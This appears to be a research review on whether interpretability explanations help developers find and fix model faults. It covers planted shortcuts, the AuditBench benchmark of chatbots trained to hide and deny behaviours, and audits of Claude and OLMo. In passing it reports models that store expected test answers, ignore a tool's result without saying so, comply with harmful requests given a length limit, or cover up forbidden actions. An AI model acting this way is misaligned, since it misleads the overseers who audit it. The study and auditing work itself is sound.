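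| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works when the user does not know the fault in advance. This slightly understates their results. Without a warning, people who saw maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the clean one, while people who saw no explanation rated both the same. Still, a rating of 3 is neutral, and a developer who feels neutral about a model may well release it.

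### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a fault even when people fail to notice it. They used a classifier in place of a person. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean image models. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty or a clean model, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

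With saliency maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of simple shapes and at least 98% of the time on another. On the second collection, it did almost as well with images without the planted signal from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

This shows that the information is there but doesn't give a developer a way to use it. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had labelled as faulty or clean, and every faulty model had the same fault. A developer would already have to know the fault to assemble such a collection.

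### Planted words

A developer of a text classifier wants to know whether an explanation will rank one or two words at the top if those words are driving the label. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which four methods explained the same model's prediction for the same film review. One method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, two ranked it as the least important, and the fourth ranked it somewhere in between.

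To find out which methods to believe, the researchers planted three kinds of shortcut in collections of film reviews and online comments, using made-up words such as "#0" and "#1":

- a single word that gives away the label
- a word that gives away the label only if another particular word is also present
- a pair of words whose order gives away the label

They added altered texts to the training data, making it 20% larger. They also inserted one word of a pair into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither word was informative alone. Models trained on this data labelled at least 99.7% of new texts correctly from the shortcut, while models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The first group of models therefore relied on the planted words, and a faithful explanation should rank those words highest.

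The table shows the share of planted words that each method put at the top of its list for IMDb film reviews. If a shortcut used two words, the researchers looked at the top two places.

| Method | BERT: single word | BERT: word with another | BERT: ordered pair | Recurrent: single word | Recurrent: word with another | Recurrent: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
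| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients from a placeholder token | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The simplest method did best on BERT and worst on the recurrent network's two-word shortcuts. A score near 0.5 on those shortcuts usually means the method found only one of the two words. In the online comments, a reader would have had to go an average of about 26 words down the list to find both words of the second kind of shortcut.

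Small choices had a large effect on the scores. On BERT, averaging the numbers in each word's gradient, instead of taking their overall size, cut the scores to between 0.34 and 0.46. The 2019 toolkit used the overall size. It took gradients of the loss rather than the probability, but both rank the words in the same order. The toolkit's saliency maps were therefore a good choice for a developer checking BERT for shortcuts of this kind, although nobody could have known that from the maps alone.

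Bastings and colleagues conclude that a method's success with one model and one type of shortcut is weak evidence that it will succeed with another. Their test also does not measure whether a person would recognize the shortcut. It counts a shortcut as found when the right words reach the top of the list. "#0" would look odd to any reader, but "Eastwood" would not look odd in a film review, and a reader who saw both words of an ordered pair highlighted would still have to work out that their order mattered.

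### Why confirming a fault is easier than finding one

A developer who already suspects the hospital tag can take a tagged image, ask for an explanation of the "pre-puberty" label, and check the corner of the map where the tag appears. Without that suspicion, the developer has to come across a tagged image by chance, look at the explanation for the right class, and realise that the highlighted corner matters.

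Readers are much more likely to notice a planted signal if it occurs often. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, so ten messages picked at random would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.78¹⁰) of including at least one that contained it. If a signal appears in one text out of a thousand, someone who reads fifty explanations has only about a 5% chance of seeing it. This helps explain why the early studies with LIME went so well, since every training photograph of a wolf had snow in it and the header words were common.

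A developer who suspects the tag can also paste it onto other X-rays and see whether the model's answer changes. Unlike the saliency maps, this test would not wrongly flag a clean model. So explanations work best when a developer needs them least. They would be most valuable for raising a suspicion in the first place, but the evidence from images that they can do this is weak.

### Attribution to internal features

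When the fault is a chatbot's general manner, the input may contain no word that reveals it. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI instead applied the gradient method to features inside the model, using a sparse autoencoder with about two million features.

They wanted to know how much less likely a bad reply would become if a given feature were no more active than usual. Let a be the model's activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the feature's direction. The feature's strength is then a · d and its usual strength is ā · d. Replacing one with the other and running the model again would give the change in the loss, L, on the reply. Doing that for two million features would cost too much, so they estimated every change from a single gradient g, the rate at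 which the loss changes with the activation:

change in L ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Suppose a feature's strength is 5 instead of its usual 1, and the loss falls by 0.02 for each extra unit of strength. Returning the feature to its usual strength should raise the loss by about 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, which makes the reply about 8% less likely. HotFlip uses the same linear approximation to estimate the effect of swapping a word. The estimate is poor if the gradient changes much between the two strengths, a problem that integrated gradients were designed to solve.

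The rest of the procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers collected pairs of replies to the same prompt from the same model, one bad and one acceptable.
2. They calculated each feature's score for both replies, averaged over the tokens of the prompt, and subtracted one from the other. This removed whatever the two replies had in common.
3. They averaged the differences over all the pairs and kept the 100 features with the largest.
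4. They checked these features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. GPT-5 graded the new replies.

They did this for two models. They got 35 pairs from a model that had been trained further on inaccurate health information and had begun to behave badly on other subjects too, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs. In both cases, suppressing many of the 100 features made the faulty model behave better, and adding many of them made a healthy model behave worse. Fewer features passed these checks when the researchers used an older method, which picks features that are more active in a faulty model than in a healthy one.

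Of the features tested, the same one had the largest effect in both cases: adding it raised general misbehaviour by 53% and undue endorsement by 40%. It is active in heated political writing, and the tokens most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". This link between the two problems would have been hard to guess from reading the replies. However, these results only show what the feature can cause when added. Subtracting features from the faulty model gives better evidence of what did cause the behaviour.

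Averaging over prompts gives the method an advantage over a saliency map, because the same feature can recur in many conversations even when the words differ. But someone must first sort the replies into good and bad, so the method can look for the cause of a fault only after a developer has noticed it.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task of finding an unknown fault in a chatbot. They gave each version of Llama-3.3-70B one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some were general, such as flattering the user. Others appeared only in certain settings, such as praising work when the user is a researcher at Anthropic, or arguing against AI regulation when a specific law comes up.

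The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described the model as having it. When asked, the models trained on documents admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models further to deny it, again in two ways. With 14 behaviours and four combinations of training for each, they produced 56 models.

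The investigator was also a language model. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After its investigation it submitted up to ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right. Ten guesses is generous, especially for common faults like flattery, but the limit was the same whichever tool the investigator used. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each tool.

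Tools that read the model's internals included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into tokens. Other tools only queried the model, for example by making it continue plain text or write the user's side of a conversation. The most effective ones used a helper model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

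In the first published results, the investigator succeeded about 37% of the time with chat alone and more than 50% with the best query tools. With the best tool for reading internals, the success rate was 44% (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Introspection Adapters*). The researchers later corrected a mistake in training and repeated the experiments, and the query tools still performed better overall.

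Tools that read internals helped with some behaviours. In one version of the model that argued against AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which listed features about AI governance, and in 14 with activation oracles. However, it found the behaviour in 15 attempts with each of two query tools. No tool for reading internals helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator had that model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The method needs no weights, but ordinary chat access does not allow it, so an outside company might not be able to use it.

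The investigator often failed to use good evidence. One model wrote programs that only stored the expected test answers. The autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. Despite this strong clue, the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Tools also produced misleading evidence. Steering a model towards honesty made it report faults it did not have, and the investigator pursued them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool's output could contain good evidence without improving the investigator's results. As with the X-rays, checking a suspicion was easier than forming the right one.

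The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the same clues.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

How the researchers planted a behaviour affected the investigator's success more than which tool it had. After the correction, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours in each. On the hardest models, nine of the twelve tools lowered the investigator's success rate compared with chat alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which combination, if any, is most like a fault that arises by accident. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether results from planted faults apply to accidental ones.

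Planted faults may be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a 2025 paper, examined 33 models with planted behaviours or beliefs. It found that training on one narrow subject leaves traces that researchers can read by comparing a model's activations before and after that training. A fault that a model picks up along with everything else it learns would probably leave fainter traces.

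Self-report may also work better on planted faults than on natural ones. Shenoy and colleagues trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. It raised the investigator's success rate on the original AuditBench models to 59%, higher than with any earlier tool. In a separate test of two behaviours, models with a simpler adapter described them in 22% and 26% of replies when the researchers had planted the behaviour after training the adapter. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviour was already in the model that the adapter was trained on. Shenoy and colleagues find it encouraging that the rates stayed above zero, but a natural fault may well be in the model before the adapter is trained.

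Planting can also damage a model in ways that make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule. Their chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules by a gentler method, most of the damage disappeared. The logit lens also tended to become better at revealing the rule in the models that recovered the most ability. In a second group of 19 models, the logit lens again worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

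Sometimes a planted fault is barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so a tool that finds nothing in one of the other six has not necessarily failed.

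A mistake in AuditBench's training data accidentally created a fault that nobody had planted. In one of the two methods for teaching models to deny their behaviour, about 11% of the examples ended with a message from the user instead of the model. The models learned to write the user's next message, and the worst affected did so in 66% of replies on a small test. The researchers found the fault by having a language model scan the investigator's transcripts for odd behaviour, then traced it to the training data. They didn't need to examine the models' internals, but this fault was conspicuous, and the scan might have missed a subtler one.

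Wang and colleagues propose that a planted fault should appear only when its trigger is present, and that the model should otherwise match the original in knowledge, conversation, reasoning and activations. Meeting these conditions would remove some obvious distortions, but it would not prove that the tools work on natural faults. To show that, researchers would need faults that arose in ordinary training and whose causes they had established by experiment. They could then plant similar faults in clean models, make them appear as often as the natural ones, and run the same tools on both sets without telling the investigator which was which. If the tools that did best on planted faults also did best on natural ones, benchmarks like AuditBench would be a sound way to choose tools. If the ranking changed, developers would have to judge each tool by its record on natural faults.

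## Whether explanations help fix faults that arise in practice

Developers have only a short record of using explanations on faults that nobody planted, although they have long been the main users of explanations. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Most of the explanation methods these organisations used served engineers debugging their own models. The people affected by the models' decisions seldom saw an explanation.

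For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two popular interpretability tools and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too readily, and few could correctly describe what the charts showed. Both studies predate chatbots, and neither measured how many faults the explanations helped repair.

In the best-documented recent cases, researchers had the language model's weights, its training data, and versions of it saved during training. A company that uses a model only through an interface usually has none of these.

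### Turning an activation into text

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers noticed that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. They investigated with a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two altered copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a description of a single activation, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone.

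Nobody knows what a correct description of an activation would be, so the researchers could not train the verbaliser on right answers. They could measure how much of the activation survived the round trip. If h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions and always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If producing the average gave an error of 0.5 and using the descriptions reduced the error to 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

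An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to better reconstructions. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies could develop a private code, so a description could score well without being readable or truthful. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score barely fell, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

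False details are a bigger problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such errors were common, and their rate barely changed during training. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. They recommend the same rules of thumb for claims about what the model was computing, although nobody can check those that way.

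### English prompts and Russian answers

In one transcript, the user wrote in English and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" in the user's message did not seem to be the cause. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The language of the coming reply appeared persistently, well before the model began writing it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. This comparison matters because the verbaliser generates false details. If it had been naming languages at random, the wrong ones would have appeared as often as the right one.

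According to the descriptions, the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker because of slight and misleading cues. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. For example, a Russian question about visas would appear in English with its answer still in Russian. A model trained on such pairs would do better if it could guess the original language of an English prompt. The researchers later found training data that fitted this account.

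Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the tool helped researchers discover the training data "that caused" the model to switch languages. In the technical paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write more cautiously that the data corroborated their hypothesis. They do not report retraining the model without the faulty pairs to see whether it stops switching languages, which would test the cause directly.

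Still, this is close to what Wallace and colleagues promised developers in 2019. The researchers formed a hypothesis from an explanation, used it to decide what to look for, and found it before the model reached customers. The descriptions alone could not have established the cause, since they contain no information about where the model's behavior came from.

The researchers may not have needed the explanation, however. A developer who sees English questions answered in Russian could run language-detection software over the training set to find every example whose prompt and response are in different languages. The results would include legitimate translation exercises, but probably also the faulty pairs, and the search doesn't require access to activations. The older Claude models that Karvonen and colleagues tested could usually guess such causes from a description of the behaviour alone.

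### An ignored tool result

Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored surprising output from software tools. In one test, the researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to run code with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number. A test that checked only the final answer would have missed this because 491 is correct.

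A developer could interpret this as deception or as something more like inattention, and the two might need different repairs. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and later used that stored result instead of the tool's. The descriptions mentioned deception and incorrectness only at the token where the model gave its answer, not before it. The researchers concluded that the model had detected the mismatch but had not planned to mislead.

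The researchers tested part of this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much a sparse autoencoder's features contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 at the tool's output. Two different methods therefore traced 491 to the same source. The conclusion about deception rests mainly on the timing of a few words in the descriptions, which is weaker evidence. The researchers did not report fixing the fault in this case.

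In another case, the model kept answering 48 although its written calculations came to 24 every time. Before using the autoencoder, the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised mathematics problems with wrong answers attached, and the autoencoder helped them investigate this.

Reading transcripts this way takes a lot of compute because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full, so someone must first decide which parts to examine.

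### Tracing a fault to training examples

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a retraining test, which provides the evidence that the language-switching case lacks. The test used OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published several intermediate versions along with the training data. One version refused harmful requests such as "Write a message spreading false information about a competitor". The next version also refused them, but often complied when the user added an instruction about length or format, such as "(no more than 50 words)".

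A length limit does not make a request any less harmful, so this effect is a form of brittleness. It arose in ordinary training and was even stronger in the 32-billion-weight version. A saliency map could at best have shown that the length limit mattered, which a developer could also discover by deleting it. Neither method would have explained where the weakness came from.

The weakness appeared during a stage called direct preference optimisation. The developers had about 378,000 prompts, each with one accepted and one rejected response, and trained the model to make responses of the accepted kind more likely. The Goodfire researchers looked for the pairs responsible in four steps:

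1. They collected 150 harmful requests with added instructions that the earlier version refused and the later version obeyed.
2. They fed both replies to the earlier version and averaged its activations over each reply. Subtracting the average for the refusal from the average for the compliant reply gave a direction, and they combined the 150 directions into one, b.
3. They did the same for each training pair, subtracting the average for the rejected response from the average for the accepted one, to get a direction d.
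4. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, b · d / (‖b‖ ‖d‖), which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Training on a pair with a high similarity should make the unwanted behaviour more likely. In one of the top five pairs, the prompt was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, the accepted response was the poem, and the rejected response was a polite refusal. The lowest-ranked pairs trained the model towards the opposite behaviour, so the training set was inconsistent about when to refuse.

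The researchers then changed the data in three ways, retrained the model each time and measured how often it complied with 120 new requests:

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses | Reported side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | None on mathematics, following instructions or refusing harmless requests |
| Swap accepted and rejected in those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at mathematics |
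| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that had generated it | 84% | None on mathematics |

This is much stronger evidence of a cause than finding examples that look suspicious. The removed pairs made up only about 8% of the data, and removing them eliminated most of the harmful responses. More than a third remained, so either the method missed some of the responsible pairs or the behaviour had other causes too. The crudest change, excluding four models, brought the biggest improvement, although the researchers used the ranking to choose those models.

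They also compared their ranking with one based on GPT-5-mini's ratings of how toxic each response was, and one from a gradient method that estimates each example's influence. The activation method worked best when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when they removed the fewest pairs they tried. Goodfire puts the cost of ranking the training set at about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

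The $30 covers only the ranking. To find suitable harmful requests, the researchers used another language model to write 8,000 candidates. For each candidate, they sampled 100 replies with the added instruction and 100 without it from each of the two versions of OLMo. GPT-5-mini then scored all 3.2 million replies, about four times the number of responses in the training set. For a single investigation, asking GPT-5-mini to go through the training data instead might well be cheaper.

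The method also starts from a known fault. Goodfire tried grouping ordinary chat prompts by the training pairs they resembled, to detect unwanted changes without knowing of a fault beforehand. Some groups showed that the model had become more willing to answer harmful requests. The researchers do not claim that grouping alone would have revealed the trick with the length limit.

### Odd patterns in the training data

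Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, began from the data instead of the behaviour. They passed texts through one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled features each text activated. The texts could come from anywhere, since the purpose was to label the data and not to explain Llama. The researchers then searched for pairs of features that occurred together unexpectedly often, using the measure

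ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j))

where p(i) is the share of texts with feature i and p(i, j) the share with both. It is 1 if the two features always occur together and 0 if they coincide only as often as chance predicts. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 prompts contain a list and 500 of the responses express a hope. Chance would bring the two together about 50 times. If they occur together 400 times, the measure is ln 8 / −ln 0.04, or about 0.65. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers kept only features whose labels had little to do with each other.

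In the training data for Tulu 3, an open model, features for mathematics, lists and typeset formulas in the prompt co-occurred with a feature for hope in the response. Many of the mathematics answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and also used it in answers to some programming questions. Meta's chat version of the same base model never used it. Jiang and colleagues traced the phrase to a formatting instruction given to the model that had generated the training data.

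A language model that searched the data in batches for correlations did not find this one. That comparison favours the autoencoder, but the fault is trivial, and a developer might also have found it by counting the most common phrases in the responses. It was harder to work out that multi-part questions and named characters triggered the phrase. To do that, the researchers wrote new prompts with and without each property and examined Tulu's responses.

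### How often attribution explains an ordinary failure

Researchers write up cases in which something interesting happened, so these cases do not show how often an explanation helps with an everyday error. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took failures from four standard tests and tried to explain as many as they could.

The method explains why a model preferred a wrong token to a better one. It uses a modified gradient calculation to divide the difference between the two tokens' scores among the words of the input. A word with a positive share pushed the model towards the wrong token, and a word with a negative share pushed it towards the better one.

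In one example, a user asked for a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma early in its first sentence, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the request should have counted against the comma, but its score showed no such effect. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the word did count against the comma.

The method needs a suitable pair of tokens. Four language models had to locate the first wrong token, with at least two agreeing and a person approving the choice. Putting the better token in its place also had to lead to a correct answer, and the model had to have preferred the wrong token by a clear margin, making it at least 2.7 times as probable. Most failures did not qualify:

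| Test | Failures | Share with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (long tasks for agents) | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 270 | 19.6% |

This leaves about 196 of 926 failures, or 21%. On three of the tests, word scores alone showed a recognisable pattern in most of the usable cases. On MATH, a substantial share remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the model's layers. For instance, no word in the problem explains why Qwen3-0.6B rounded 1.0175²⁰ to 1.40 instead of 1.41.

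The requirements are deliberately strict. Looser ones would cover more failures, but with less certainty. Many errors, however, have no single wrong token. A long argument may go wrong gradually, or a model may be unable to solve the problem from any starting point.

In the most common pattern, the model gave too little weight to a relevant word, such as "commas". This finding adds little to what a developer can see by comparing the request with the reply, though it makes some other causes less likely, such as another part of the prompt pushing the model towards a comma. Tan and colleagues also showed that the scores had identified words that affected the model's choice, since masking about two of the highest-scoring words was usually enough to make the model stop preferring the wrong token.

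They suggest that developers could use such scores to rewrite prompts or choose which tokens to emphasise in training, but the main experiments only diagnose failures. Those failures also came from models with at most 4 billion weights, which often ignore plain instructions. A leading model's remaining errors may be more like the arithmetic case.

### What developers can find without an explanation

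Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their tool with a search of the training data, but only on a planted fault. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose makers had trained it to exploit supposed weaknesses in reward models, which score replies during training. The makers had introduced the idea through invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. This training made the model do odd things, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI investigator had to discover what these habits had in common.

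Without access to training data, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. But when the researchers let it search the collection that contained the invented documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately. The autoencoder then gave no benefit and, if anything, distracted the investigator.

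The result changed again when the investigator could also search the data from the later training stages. It spent most of its effort on those stages, which did not contain the documents, and the autoencoder improved its success rate. An explanation can therefore help a developer who has the data but is searching the wrong part of it.

Some faults cannot be traced to any single training document. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* (2026) that simple methods such as language-model judges can trace a behaviour that is obvious in the training data, but that a behaviour whose signal is faint and spread over many examples is much harder to trace. A model trained on another model's replies can inherit unwanted traits even after developers have filtered out the replies that plainly display them, and a keyword search will not find the source of those traits. The language-switching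 fault was easier to trace because anyone who looked at one of the faulty pairs could see what was wrong with it.

Tools that read a model's internals have had mixed results in detecting harmful text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons as detectors. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they could save a developer the work of labelling. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. That baseline also read the model's activations, so the result is evidence against only one way of using a model's internals.

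### Laboratories' own assessments

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind have given up full reverse-engineering as their main aim. They now choose problems on which interpretability should have an advantage over other approaches, and measure progress by experiment. Neel Nanda said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested influenced this change.

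Anthropic's team has made a similar shift, and Lindsey lists finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour among its current priorities. This work has become more necessary because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know which features of the situation influenced the model and what it represented internally when it acted. They may be unable to reproduce the original circumstances, which makes it harder to rely on changing the input and rerunning the model.

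Statements like these are somewhat credible, since a team has little reason to announce that its earlier goal was too ambitious, but they are still judgements by people who build the tools. Anthropic assigns researchers to find root causes, which shows that it expects the work to help. Only the outcomes of investigations can show whether it has.

### A record of cases

The published cases don't show how often explanations help, because nobody knows how many investigations ended without a result. A laboratory could fix this by keeping a register of faults that arise in practice. It would record each fault as soon as someone noticed it, before anyone tried to explain it, and keep the entry whatever the outcome.

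Each fault would then go to two teams of similar skill. Both would have the transcripts and the training data, and could edit prompts, search the data and retrain the model. Only one team would have tools that read activations or score words. Each team would write down its suspected cause before testing it. A cause would count as confirmed if removing it and retraining made the fault much rarer, but an equally large random change to the data did not. For faults that come from the prompt, editing the prompt could replace retraining.

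The register should include the time and computing power each team spent and the false leads it followed. It should also record whether the repair lasted and whether it made the model worse at anything else, since swapping labels made OLMo slightly worse at mathematics. If the teams with explanations confirmed more causes, or confirmed the same ones sooner without using more computing power, developers would have good reason to use the tools. If the teams without explanations did equally well, searching and retraining would be enough for faults of that kind.

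Showing that explanations help would take many faults, not just a few impressive cases. Suppose that ordinary methods find the cause of half of all faults and explanations raise this to 65%. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 170 faults for each approach if the teams worked on different faults, and fewer if they worked on the same ones. Few laboratories have that many well-documented faults, so several would need to pool their records. They would also need to sort the faults by how plainly the cause appears in the training data, because a collection consisting mostly of mistranslated prompts would favour searching the data, while faint, inherited traits might favour explanations.
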